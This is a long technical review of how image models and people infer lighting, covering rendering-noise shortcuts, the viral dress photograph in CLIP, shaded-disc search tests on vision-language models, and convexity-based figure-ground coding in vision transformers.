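Flachot and colleagues made the scenes described so far with rasterisation, a rendering method that leaves no random noise. Most photorealistic images come from ray tracing, which simulates the paths that light takes through a scene. *On the Use of Deep Active Semi-Supervised Learning for Fast Rendering in Global Illumination* uses a version in which paths leave the camera and bounce off surfaces in random directions, and the luminance of a pixel is the average of its paths' contributions. Because the number of paths is limited, this average is noisy. The noise is usually worse in shadow, because fewer paths reach the light from there.

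A simplified renderer shows how a network could use this. Take a sheet of dark paper in sunlight and a sheet of pale paper in shadow, both with a luminance of 18. Suppose half the paths from the dark paper reach the light but only 5% of those from the pale paper do, and that all successful paths from the same sheet contribute equally. The standard deviation between neighbouring pixels is then:

| Paths per pixel | Dark paper in sunlight | Pale paper in shadow |
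|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The two sheets have the same average luminance, but the pale one is about four times as grainy. A network could therefore tell them apart from the grain alone. Using more paths makes the grain fainter but doesn't change this ratio, so the grain still carries information about the light.

To find out whether networks learn this cue, Flachot and colleagues rendered the test pictures again with a ray tracer, using 128 samples per pixel, which left visible noise in the shadows. They also rendered 128,000 new training scenes this way and trained the same design on them three times. The table compares the resulting networks, tested on noisy pictures, with people viewing the original noise-free ones:

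| Version of the scene | People, noise-free pictures | Noise-trained networks, noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All cues | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Contrast silenced | 0.09 | 1.01 |
| Shading removed | Little change | 0.87 |
| Shadows removed | Little change | 0.95 |
| Shading and shadows removed | Little change | 0.78 |
| No cues | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The same people also viewed the noisy pictures in two of the versions. They scored 0.29 with all cues and 0.00 with none, so the noise didn't help them and may have made the task slightly harder.

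The new networks had almost perfect constancy, which hardly depended on the floor's shadows. Flachot and colleagues emphasize the 0.07, which was significantly above zero in a condition where rendering noise was the only cue they knew of. I find this number less convincing than the rest of the evidence because it is small and people averaged 0.04 in the same condition when the pictures contained no noise.

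The no-cue condition could also understate how much the networks used noise. The pixels around the two patches came from a picture with the lamp off, so they had the noise of a dim room. A network that estimates noise over an area larger than the patch would therefore misjudge the light there. The score of 0.78 without shading and shadows is also hard to interpret, because the cubes and walls kept their natural shading as well as their noise.

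A more direct test would add grain to one patch of a noise-free picture while keeping the patch's average luminance constant. If the network uses grain to estimate illuminance, it should estimate a higher reflectance and a lower illuminance for the grainier patch. Increasing the grain in steps would show how strong the effect is.

### Why a benchmark would miss it

A benchmark usually tests a network on new images from the same source as its training images. If a ray tracer made both sets, both contain the same relation between noise and light, and a network that uses it scores higher. The noise-trained networks would look better, with ratios of 0.97 against 0.79. Flachot and colleagues note that many of the large image collections for separating reflectance from illumination are ray-traced, so networks trained on them may have the same problem.

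Switching renderers reveals the problem. In the 2024 abstract, networks trained on noise-free images did about equally well on noise-free, slightly noisy and very noisy test images, but those trained on ray-traced images did best on ray-traced images and worst on noise-free ones. This is stronger evidence than the 0.07 figure because it doesn't depend on composites.

The cue would also be missing from real photographs. A camera's random noise depends largely on how much light reaches the sensor, so the dark paper in sunlight and the pale paper in shadow, which have the same luminance, would be about equally grainy. A network that had learned to estimate illuminance from grain might then estimate the same illuminance for both sheets.

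Testing on photographs can therefore reveal a problem but may not identify its cause. Rendering quality was already a practical concern for Li and Snavely (2018) in *CGIntrinsics*. They re-rendered an existing collection of indoor scenes with 8,192 samples per pixel instead of 512, which raised the time per image from a reported 31 seconds to about 30 minutes. A network trained only on their images beat the previous best results on two collections of real photographs. Sixteen times as many samples should reduce noise to about a quarter, all else being equal, but they also changed the rendering algorithm and the conversion to ordinary image brightness. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from weakening the noise cue.

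Flachot and colleagues recommend training on rasterised images, or on a mixture of rasterised and ray-traced ones, and suggest that noise-removal software might also work. Noise removal would need its own check, because software that smooths shadows more than lit areas could replace the grain with a blur that also marks the shadows. Rendering the same test scenes with and without noise removal, and with a rasteriser, would show whether the network's answers still depend on how the images were made.

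## The photograph of the dress in image models

The tests so far mostly removed cues or made them uninformative. A photograph of a striped dress that went viral in February 2015 leaves the cues in place, but they support two interpretations of the lighting. Some people see a blue and black dress, and others see a white and gold one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* that this ambiguity leaves a measurable trace in image models. There is good evidence that the colours people see depend on the lighting they assume, but the evidence from models is much weaker, partly because Chen and colleagues never obtained a model's estimate of the dress's colours.

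### Two dresses, one set of pixels

The real dress is blue and black, but its pixels in the photograph are a light blue and a brown. Suppose a pixel on the body of the dress has red, green and blue values of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.40, and a pixel on the lace has 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. (These are illustrative numbers, not measurements.) Dividing each value by the light in the same channel gives the reflectance:

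| Assumed light (red, green, blue) | Body | Lace |
|---|---|---|
| Dim and bluish (0.30, 0.35, 0.50) | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 (white) | 0.40, 0.29, 0.16 (gold) |
| Bright and yellowish (1.20, 1.00, 0.80) | 0.20, 0.28, 0.50 (blue) | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 (black) |

Any photograph allows this sort of arithmetic, but few divide people. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, attribute the split to an unusual coincidence of colours. The colours of the dress vary mostly along a single line that closely follows the range of natural daylight, from yellowish to bluish, and the average colour of the background is close to the same line. The difference between dress and background could therefore come from the cloth, or from a yellowish light that reaches the background but not the dress. When Gegenfurtner and colleagues rotated the photograph's colours away from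 the daylight range, everyone reported similar colours.

The effect also occurs with the real dress. *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* describes a demonstration in which 86% of viewers called it blue and black under a single white light. Under a bluish and a yellowish lamp together, 46% called it blue and black, 12% called it white and gold, and 42% gave other answers.

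In *#TheDress*, Hesslinger and Carbon (2016) scrambled the photograph to reduce its information about the lighting, and the difference between the two groups of viewers shrank. The disagreement therefore depends partly on context that a reduced image would lack. The full photograph is also less likely to be out-of-distribution for a model, but its cues are balanced only for people, so a model might get a clear answer from them.

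### What people assume about the light

In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to name the dress's colours in their own words. 57% described it as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, and 11% as blue and brown. Chen and colleagues describe two camps of roughly equal size, which these figures don't support. One of the three works they cite for the claim is a 2011 medical review that predates the photograph.

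Witzel and colleagues had 31 people adjust a disc to match the dress, and later to match the light they thought fell on it. People who reported a bluer light tended to report a yellower dress, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.72 without outliers. This correlation alone could mean that people worked out the light from the colours they had already seen.

To rule this out, Witzel and colleagues showed another 20 people the same dress pasted into either a shaded or a sunlit scene before showing them the original. They designed the scenes so that contrast with the surroundings would push the colours the opposite way. The first picture still influenced how people saw the original, although *Computational modeling of color perception with biologically plausible spiking neural networks* notes that it did not predict everyone's answer. In a similar experiment by Lafer-Sousa and colleagues, 64% of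 white-and-gold viewers switched to blue and black when the dress appeared in a warmly lit scene, and 80% of blue-and-black viewers switched the other way in a cool one. Contrast may have contributed to those switches.

Larger surveys also support the role of lighting. Wallisch's *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (2017) uses responses from about 13,000 people. Those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as gold than those who assumed artificial light, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Color You See "The Dress" Might Depend On When You Wake Up*. It is less clear which property of the light matters. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, found that the groups assumed different colours for the light, but not different intensities or directions.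 Martinovic (2019), in *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, found that white-and-gold viewers more often reported light from behind.

None of this shows that each person has one fixed default light. Witzel and colleagues also asked people to adjust a plain disc on a black background until it looked grey, which should reveal any general bias in what people see as neutral. These settings did not predict how people saw the dress (r = −0.02), so the assumption that matters seems to be specific to this scene. Similarly, knowing which light a network assumes for a uniform field might not let a tester predict how it interprets the photograph. Experience may also matter. In Wallisch's surveys, early risers, who presumably see more daylight, were slightly more likely to see white and gold, but Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found only a similar trend that was not statistically significant.

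### A jump that a smooth model has to approximate

Chen and colleagues start from the preferred interpretation of an image, which is the most probable combination of surface and light that would produce it. For an image *c*, reflectance *R* and light *I*, the preferred light is

*g*(*c*) = the *I* that maximises p(*R*, *I*), given that *R* × *I* = *c*.

A small change to an image usually changes *g* only slightly. But for some images, two very different combinations are equally probable. These images form a boundary, and a small change that crosses it switches the preferred interpretation from one combination to the other. Chen and colleagues claim that the dress photograph lies on such a boundary.

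A neural network tends to learn a smooth function, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. To estimate how steep, Chen and colleagues look for the function *f* that minimises

∫ (*f* − *g*)² + λ(*f*′)².

The first term penalises departures from the preferred interpretation, which here can be the reflectance as well as the light. The second penalises steepness, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The solution averages *g* over neighbouring images, with weights that fall off exponentially over a distance of about √λ. At the boundary, its slope is approximately

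|Δ*g*| / (2√λ),

where Δ*g* is the size of the jump. In the example above, the red reflectance of the dress's body jumps from 0.8 to 0.2, so Δ*g* is 0.6 in size. The slope is 3 if λ is 0.01, and 30 if λ is 0.0001. Exactly at the boundary the output is 0.5, which is the reflectance of neither dress.

The mathematics is standard, but it may not describe trained networks. It assumes that the correct answer in training is always the preferred interpretation. However, nearly identical images can come from white cloth in one scene and blue cloth in another, and a network that minimises squared error learns to predict something close to the average reflectance. If the probability of white cloth falls from 55% to 45% across the boundary, the average red reflectance falls only from 0.53 to 0.47. The average changes steeply only if a small change in the image shifts the probabilities a lot. Chen and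 colleagues also don't vary λ in either experiment, so the predicted relation between smoothness and slope remains untested.

### The decomposition test

The first experiment used two existing networks for intrinsic image decomposition, the task of splitting an image into reflectance and illumination. The main network processed 1,998 computer-generated indoor scenes from Li and Snavely's CGIntrinsics collection. Chen and colleagues shifted the colour temperature of each image 500 K up and down from four reference values between 3,500 and 8,000 K (lower is yellower, higher is bluer), and made comparable changes to brightness and saturation. For each pixel, they recorded the largest change in estimated reflectance, then checked whether sensitive pixels also had larger errors in the unaltered image.

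They report both ordinary correlations and partial correlations, which remove whatever each kind of sensitivity shares with the other two:

| Network | Correlation with error | Colour temperature | Brightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, 1,998 images | Ordinary | 0.547 | 0.399 | 0.313 |
| Main network, 1,998 images | Partial | 0.409 | 0.087 | 0.021 |
| Diffusion network, 100 images | Ordinary | 0.410 | 0.318 | 0.212 |
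| Diffusion network, 100 images | Partial | 0.287 | 0.098 | 0.033 |

Sensitivity to colour temperature is clearly the best predictor of error here. Its advantage is smaller within individual images, where its correlation with error is on average only 0.060 higher than that of brightness for the main network. For the diffusion network, this difference is not significant (p = 0.46).

A correlation between sensitivity and error doesn't require a boundary, however. It would also appear in a network that has one fixed default and never jumps between interpretations, such as one that corrects perfectly for the brightness of the light but always treats the light as colourless. If the light contains 10% too much red, this network estimates red reflectances of 0.8 and 0.2 as 0.88 and 0.22, so the errors are 0.08 and 0.02. Another 10% of red changes the estimates by 0.088 and 0.022, so the surface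 with the larger error is also more sensitive. Controlling for brightness wouldn't remove this correlation, because the network's estimates don't change with brightness.

Measuring the estimated reflectance across a fine series of tints would distinguish the two explanations. A jump should produce two fairly level stretches with a steep section between them, while the colourless-light network's estimate should change steadily. The dress is the obvious image to start with, because a decomposition network's reflectance output would show directly whether it estimates white or blue cloth. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

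### The CLIP test

Chen and colleagues used the dress photograph only with encoders, mainly CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP's encoder outputs 768 unlabelled numbers for each image. They recoloured the photograph at 75 colour temperatures from 3,000 to 10,000 K and treated the lists of numbers as points along a path. They measured the path's curvature, its change in direction divided by the distance travelled.

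The curvature peaked at 73.03 at a colour temperature of 6,473 K, close to the standard daylight D65 at 6,504 K. For an image of a blue dress generated with Google's Gemini, the highest peak was 34.75, with no comparable peak near D65. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as CLIP crossing the boundary between the two dresses.

This interpretation requires more than a jump in CLIP's output. If training smoothed a jump, the path would contain a fast but nearly straight stretch, with any bends at the ends, and the curvature measure ignores speed by design. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the output changes continuously but turns a corner at the boundary. They show that smoothing such a corner produces a curvature peak, but not that two competing interpretations would produce the corner.

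The location of the peak is a bigger problem, because it is almost exactly where the photograph is unaltered. Each image in the sweep is the original photograph converted from 6,504 K to another temperature, so at 6,504 K the conversion changes nothing. If part of CLIP's output reflects how artificially tinted an image looks, that part would decrease as the sweep approached the original and increase afterwards, which would bend the path at the same place. The generated dress had no peak there in the same sweep, which counts against this explanation, but one generated image is weak evidence of how photographs behave in general.

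CLIP may also have learned this particular photograph. It trained on images and captions from the web, where the dress was famous, so it could respond to the unaltered photograph differently than it would to one of an unknown dress.

The other encoders fit this explanation fairly well. According to the main text, the same pattern recurs in three of them, but the results in the appendix are less clear. DINOv2 has a sharp peak, DINOv1 has a weaker one, and MAE has the flattest response. The paper graphs these results but doesn't give the values. The standard versions of DINOv1 and MAE were trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are older than the dress, while DINOv2 was trained on a much larger and later collection from the web. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the differences to how strongly each training method favours the preferred interpretation, although they argue in the same appendix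 that all four methods lead to it.

The peak may also be a measurement artifact, because curvature divides by distance and can become large where the encoder's output barely changes. If the steps are 31% shorter, a sideways fluctuation of the same size produces 2.1 times the curvature, which is enough to turn 34.75 into 73. Chen and colleagues smoothed the path to reduce noise, but the step lengths would be needed to tell whether short steps inflated the peak. The exact temperature of the peak is also uncertain, since 75 logarithmically spaced values would include about 6,445 and 6,551 K but not 6,473 K.

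Even if CLIP has a boundary between two interpretations, there is no particular reason for it to pass through this photograph. People can disagree about the dress without each person being equally likely to see either version. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people after a few days, only three reported different colours. People may have boundaries in different places, and a network's boundary would depend on its training data. Curvature also doesn't show which colours CLIP represents on either side of a bend, so a sharp bend at 6,473 K is compatible with CLIP representing the dress as blue throughout.

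### Controls that would help

A simple control would be to recolour the photograph from green to magenta. Like the usual sweep, this one passes through the unaltered image, but it should produce a much smaller peak if changing the colour temperature is what moves the image across the boundary. An equally large peak would suggest that CLIP is responding to the original photograph itself. Running the usual sweep on several hundred ordinary photographs of clothes would show how often they also produce a peak near 6,504 K.

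The composite scenes from the human experiments would test the role of ambiguity more directly. They contain the same dress pixels but make the lighting clear, so a peak caused by ambiguity should weaken or move to another temperature. The composites are also less natural than the original, and testers would need to allow for this.

New ambiguous images would reduce the influence of the dress photograph's fame. Chandra and colleagues describe two studies that produced such images. Witzel and Toscani (2020) transferred the dress's colours to other objects and found that the illusion survived. Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) photographed coloured slippers and white socks under a light that made the slippers look grey, and some people saw grey slippers and coloured socks. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* is about a second viral photograph, though models may have seen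 that one too. The computed eraser images of Chandra and colleagues are especially suitable because they come with control images on which people largely agreed. Showing both sets to a decomposition network would reveal whether its reflectance estimates are more sensitive to small tints in the ambiguous images than in the controls, and which surface colours it estimates.

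## Shaded discs and the direction of light

In a group of grey discs, the ones that fade from white at the top to black at the bottom usually look like bumps, and the ones that fade the other way look like dents. This suggests that people assume light comes from above, and vision scientists have used such discs to measure the assumed direction. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the same assumption in vision-language models. Its best evidence is that one model responds differently to the two kinds of disc, which could happen without any assumption about light. Testing networks that output shape directly is more informative.

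### Why the picture doesn't settle the shape

The luminance of a matte surface depends on the angle between the surface and the light. Let **n** be the direction that a point on the surface faces and **l** the direction toward the light, both written as arrows of length 1. Then luminance is proportional to

**n** · **l** = *n*ₓ*l*ₓ + *n*ᵧ*l*ᵧ + *n*𝓏*l*𝓏,

where *x* points right, *y* points up and *z* points toward the viewer. Pushing a bump in to make a dent reverses the signs of *n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ. If the light moves to the opposite side, *l*ₓ and *l*ᵧ change sign too, and the products stay the same.

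Suppose the upper part of a bump faces (0, 0.6, 0.8) and light comes from above, from that same direction. The dot product of the two directions is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The lower part of the bump faces (0, −0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.28. In a dent, the upper part faces downward, so light from below, at (0, −0.6, 0.8), gives 1 for the upper part and 0.28 for the lower part. The bump lit from above and the dent lit from below therefore look identical, as long as nothing casts a shadow and no light bounces between surfaces.

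The observer's answer therefore reveals which light direction they assume. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, scores an answer as light from above if the observer calls a disc with a white top a bump, and as light from below if they call it a dent.

### Measuring the assumption in people

A single disc is a poor test because people have a second default assumption, that objects bulge outward. According to Adams and Elder (2014), in *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, a disc shown alone looks convex whatever the direction of its shading. This assumption is different from the preference for regions with convex outlines in flat images. Adams and Elder therefore showed two shaded objects with opposite gradients. If one light falls on both, one must be a bump and the other a dent.

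Ten people judged whether objects were convex. The objects' gradients pointed in 24 directions, 15° apart. Each display showed two objects for one second, and halfway through, a star marked the one to judge. When both objects were matte, people called exactly half of them convex. The percentages of "convex" judgments for opposite gradients added up to almost exactly 100%, as expected with a single light.

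Adams and Elder then fitted a Bayesian model to the choices. The distribution of assumed light directions peaked 3.0° from overhead on average, with a standard error of 3.8°, so the peak was indistinguishable from overhead. The preference was broad. The distribution was 68.9° wide at half its height, so a light about 34° to either side of the peak was half as probable as one at the peak.

Other evidence can outweigh it. A glossy highlight on the judged object alone raised the share of "convex" answers to 64%, compared with 46% when only the other object had one, probably because the rim of a deep dent can block the light needed to make a highlight. When both objects had highlights, the "convex" rates for opposite gradients added up to 120%, so people must sometimes have seen two bumps. That requires a different light on each, so the assumption of a single light can be outweighed too.

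A simpler curve is enough to find the direction. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, used

p(convex) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* cos θ + *c* sin θ)),

where θ is the rotation of the picture. The assumed direction is arctan(*c*/*b*), with 0° for overhead and negative values for the left. If *b* is 2 and *c* is −0.5, for example, the direction is −14°.

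The term *a* represents a tendency to answer "convex" at every angle. It doesn't appear in the formula for the direction, so a moderate habit of favoring one answer should not distort the result. An extreme habit leaves too little variation in the answers to fit. Kobayashi and colleagues had to exclude one person who answered "concave" 97.3% of the time.

### A different light for shape and for lightness

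Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether people assume light comes from the same direction when they judge shape and shades of grey. For shape, people saw a honeycomb of seven hexagons with shaded edges and reported whether the middle one stuck out or sank in. For lightness, they saw two copies of the same grey surface, one rotated by 180°, and chose the one that looked darker. The copy that seems to face upward tends to look darker, which would happen if the visual system assumes that more light falls on it and corrects for this.

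| Group (20 people each) | Assumed light, shape task | Assumed light, lightness task |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese speakers | 22.0° left of overhead | 1.4° left |
| Mostly speakers of European languages | 15.0° left | 1.1° right |

The difference between the tasks was significant in both groups. A person's direction in one task also didn't significantly predict their direction in the other (r = 0.05 and 0.33). This is weaker evidence for two separate defaults, because with 20 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant. Adams found in 2007 that results on shape, visual search and surface colour tasks were positively correlated. Kobayashi and colleagues reply that all three tasks depended partly on judging convexity. They also acknowledge that simple image features may contribute to their lightness effect, so the lightness task may not measure only assumed light.

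Even with these doubts, it is risky to assume that a system has a single default light. In shape judgments, the assumed light was close to overhead with Adams and Elder's paired objects but 15° to 22° to the left with the honeycomb. Similarly, a network that outputs both depth and reflectance might produce a depth map that fits light from the upper left and a reflectance map that fits light from directly above. A tester who measured only one map would miss the difference. A reported default should therefore specify the task and the type of picture.

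The lighting in the room can also affect how people interpret shaded discs. Proulx printed the discs on paper and varied the position of a lamp. All five people with an overhead lamp answered as if the discs were lit from above. With the lamp below the picture in an otherwise dark room, the average score was 0.48, where 1 means light from above and 0 means light from below. Six of the 14 people gave answers that matched the lamp's position. When a board blocked the beam from reaching the paper, the score was 0.35, and seven of nine people gave answers that mostly matched the lamp's position. These groups are small, but because the effect remained when the beam was blocked, light on the grain of the paper probably did not cause it.

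### Searching for the odd disc

Burden and colleagues gave models a visual search task. Each image contained up to 18 shaded discs on a grey background. One disc, the target, had the opposite gradient to the rest and could appear lit from the top, bottom, left or right. The model had to say which quarter of the image the target was in, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The study had 90 human participants, but they were split among three search tasks, and only 30 did this one. They saw each image for 1.5 seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the models, it averages the accuracies that Burden and colleagues list for the four quarters:

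| Target appears lit from | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 91% | 73% | 43% | 50% |
| Top | 81% | 55% | 33% | 51% |
| Left | 63% | 38% | 30% | 44% |
| Right | 67% | 43% | 30% | 38% |

People and all three models did better with vertical gradients than with horizontal ones. People, GPT-4o and Claude also found bottom-lit targets more easily than top-lit ones, but Llama did not. Burden and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, have learned natural regularities, such as overhead light, from their training images.

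Claude's scores are hard to interpret because it chose the bottom-left quarter in 61% to 68% of trials, depending on the condition. Targets appeared about equally often in each quarter, so this bias can't produce the advantage for bottom-lit targets, but it pushes all four scores toward 25%. GPT-4o had a similar bias with horizontal gradients, choosing the bottom-right quarter in more than half of trials.

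As discs were added, GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly for bottom-lit targets (r = 0.20) and fell slightly for top-lit ones (r = −0.12), which widened the gap between the two conditions. People's accuracy stayed level.

All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by their developers, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. A newer study, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 image and video generators on a related question. In one set of computer-generated scenes, it mirrored the central object from left to right, so that its shading no longer matched its surroundings. In other scenes, it mirrored the shadows or reflections on the floor. For the best model, the resulting change in prediction error correlated at 0.64 with how unnatural people found the altered scenes. These tests measure whether a generator is sensitive to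 inconsistent lighting within a scene. They don't test for a default assumption that light comes from above, because left-to-right mirroring doesn't change whether an object is lit from above or below.

### Shape or just brightness?

Burden and colleagues did not ask the models whether a disc was a bump or a dent. Their labels "top-lit" and "bottom-lit" apply only if every disc is a bump. A bump lit from below has the same shading as a dent lit from above, so if the light comes from overhead, the "bottom-lit" target is a dent among bumps.

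The result is harder to interpret because the prompt described the discs as spheres lit from different directions. Spheres bulge outward, so this description rules out dents. The shading alone then determines the direction of the light, and a model that took the prompt literally would not need a default assumption.

The two vertical conditions use essentially the same pictures, turned upside down. A model that treated up and down alike would score the same on both, so GPT-4o evidently treats up and down differently. One possible reason is that it assumes light comes from above. But outdoor photographs also tend to be brighter at the top because of the sky, so GPT-4o may have been trained on more regions that get darker toward the bottom, which would make a region with the opposite pattern stand out. This explanation doesn't require GPT-4o to infer shape or the direction of light, and it could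 also account for the advantage of vertical gradients over horizontal ones.

The human results have the same weakness, but separate bump-or-dent measurements in people support the lighting explanation. Burden and colleagues examined Llama's internal activity and could read out information about the shading only in later layers. That might suggest something more complex than brightness, but Llama is also the model that showed no advantage for bottom-lit targets.

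A useful control would replace each smooth gradient with a hard edge between a light half and a dark half. Such a disc keeps the difference in brightness between top and bottom but looks flat. If the gap between 73% and 55% remained, brightness would be enough to explain it. Hard edges might make the search easier, so testers would need to reduce the contrast until average accuracy matched the original task.

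The decisive control would keep the discs the same but surround them with ordinary objects whose shading and cast shadows clearly show light from below. The prompt should also call the discs "shapes" instead of "spheres". GPT-4o's advantage should shrink or reverse if it comes from assuming overhead light, because the discs with bright bottoms would now be the bumps. It should stay about the same if it comes from familiarity with bright tops.

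Neither control would measure the light direction a model assumes, because the search task uses only four directions. To measure it, testers could show the model pairs of oppositely shaded discs at 24 angles, ask whether the marked disc is a bump or a dent, and fit the curve that Kobayashi and colleagues used. However, a forced choice might prompt an estimate the model would not otherwise make.

### Networks that output shape

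Some networks avoid this problem because they output a map of depth or surface direction. *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) tested several of them on images designed to be readable as either convex or concave. Wonder3D and Marigold, both derived from the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to produce the shape that fits light from above. On two images where light from above implies a dent, both networks usually produced a dent, while a third, Depth Anything, produced a bump.

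These pictures give more direct evidence of an overhead-light default than the search results do, but there are only a handful of them. Depth Anything may have a stronger bias toward convex shapes. Turning each picture upside down would help separate the two defaults. The model's output should then shift toward the other shape if it has an overhead-light default, but still show a bump if it has a convexity default.

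Han and colleagues' own network can produce different shapes from the same grey image, depending on the random noise it starts from. It is a small diffusion model that turns this noise into a map of surface directions, guided by the image. It works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At each step, a correction pushes neighbouring patches to join smoothly and makes the surface directions within each patch fit together. The process runs at a fine scale, then coarser ones, then fine again, because working at one scale tends to leave visible seams.

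An image of four bumps or dents could have 2⁴ = 16 interpretations if each could flip independently. People usually see only two, because they assume that one light falls on all four. Han and colleagues reproduce this effect with an explicit rule. The rule calculates the light direction that best fits each patch's current shape, sorts these directions into two clusters, and flips the patches in the smaller cluster from bump to dent or the reverse. It assumes a single main light but no particular direction for it.

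### How the training data shifts the answers

The balance between bumps and dents depended heavily on the training data. Han and colleagues used about 8,000 computer-generated images of 400 everyday objects and added a flipped copy of every patch that lay entirely inside an object, so bumps and dents were equally common in those patches. They also trained a version without the flipped copies. The table shows how far 100 samples from each network were from an even split between the two correct shapes, where lower is better:

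| Test image | With flipped copies | Without flipped copies | Wonder3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four circles | 12.6 | 33.8 | 30.9 |
| Nested rings | 30.0 | 39.6 | 39.0 |
| Star | 17.3 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| Snake | 18.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |

On the circles, which most resemble the classic discs, the network trained without flipped copies did slightly worse than Wonder3D. Han and colleagues suspect this is because round shapes in the training images are mostly convex. The network's ability to return both shapes for a disc therefore came largely from training it on both, not from the diffusion method alone.

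The balanced version, which allowed both interpretations, was less accurate than the version without flipped copies on photographs of six out of seven real objects. For a model frog, its error was 21.5°, compared with 15.6° for the version without flipped copies. Real objects mostly bulge outward, so a preference for convexity helps with ordinary pictures.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained two networks on the same shapes, without flipped copies, and varied only the lighting. The first network's training images were lit equally often from above and below, while 80% of the second's were lit from above. The test image could be read as either a dent lit from above or a bump lit from below. Over 50 samples, the first network returned a fairly balanced mix of dents and bumps, while the second returned dents more often.

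Because the shapes stayed the same, this selective retraining can show where a default comes from. However, the test used only one network per condition and one image, and the paper plots the samples without counting them. A count could be compared with the prediction from Bayes' rule. If bumps and dents are equally common in training, a network that samples in proportion to probability should return about 40 dents out of 50. If bumps are twice as common, the odds for a dent fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which gives about 33. If bumps are four times as common, the two preferences cancel and the network should return about 25 of each, even though it has learned that light usually comes from above.

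## Convex shapes as figures in vision transformers

A border between two regions of an image usually belongs to only one of them. In a photograph of a dark hill against the sky, the border is the edge of the hill, and the sky continues behind it. Vision scientists call the region in front the figure and the region behind it the ground. When there are few other cues, people tend to see the convex side, the one that bulges outward, as the figure.

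Two studies from 2026 looked for the same preference in vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which pass information between patches. The studies found that the internal activity of many transformers favors the convex side, and that weakening a single attention head can stop one model from filling in a convex shape. It is less clear that this head encodes a general assumption about figures.

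### How strong is the preference in people?

People's tendency to see convex regions as figures is surprisingly weak when an image has only two regions. In *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, Peterson and Campbell (2023) showed students black-and-white displays for a tenth of a second, followed by a distracting pattern. The students reported whether a red marker lay on the region they saw as the figure. With two regions, they chose the convex side 49% to 55% of the time, depending on the delay before the pattern. With eight alternating regions, they chose convex regions up to 71% of the time. In an earlier study by Peterson and Salvagio without the distracting pattern, the rate reached 85% to 90% with eight regions but was only slightly above chance with two.

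The increase occurred only when all the concave regions had the same colour. Peterson and Campbell describe a Bayesian model that explains this with a second prior, that backgrounds tend to be uniform in colour. A simplified calculation shows why the second prior matters. Suppose the odds that the convex side of a single border is the figure are only 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%. If all the concave regions in an eight-region display are parts of one background, the convex side must be the figure at all seven borders or at none. If the borders are treated as independent evidence, the odds multiply to 1.3⁷ ≈ 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%.

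Other human results fit this pattern. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* (van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2026), ten people saw 87% of convex regions as figures in textured, multi-region strips. In *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences in an individual*, the control participants chose the convex region only 55.7% of the time, not significantly above chance. The preference can also disappear when other cues compete with it. *Perceptual representation and effectiveness of local figure–ground cues in natural contours* balanced convexity, closure and symmetry in pieces of natural outlines, and only closure significantly predicted people's judgements. A network that picks the convex side of a two-region image 60% of the time would therefore not be doing worse than people.

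### Reading figure and ground from a transformer

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* tested 25 models on two-region images. The researchers froze each model and trained a linear classifier on photographs with one main object. For a patch with internal activity **f**, the classifier's estimate is

p(figure) = σ(**w** · **f** + *b*),

where **w** is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The classifier receives one patch at a time, so it cannot compare the two sides of a border itself. Any information about the shape of a region must already be in the patch's activity.

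BEiT-3-L is a large model that learned partly by filling in hidden patches. On new photographs, its classifier labelled 98.1% of patches correctly. Using position alone gives 79.8%, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. When the researchers refilled the object and its background with random textures or colours, the classifier still got 98.6% right, so it did not depend on texture.

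The convexity images contained no recognisable object. A parabola at a random angle divided each image into two regions, which the researchers filled with random textures or colours. In some versions, they also split the convex region into two parts with different fills. The convex region covered either 20% to 30% or 70% to 80% of the image, equally often, so simple rules based on size or closeness to the centre classified at most 55% of patches correctly.

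The researchers then applied the photograph-trained classifiers to these images and counted "figure" as the correct answer for the convex side. They also trained new classifiers directly on convexity images. The table gives the share of patches that each classifier labelled correctly, for some of the 25 models:

| Model | Classifier trained on photographs | Classifier trained on convexity images |
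|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L (highest) | 0.730 | 0.977 |
| CLIP-B | 0.675 | 0.915 |
| BEiT-L | 0.659 | 0.963 |
| BEiT-B | 0.632 | 0.935 |
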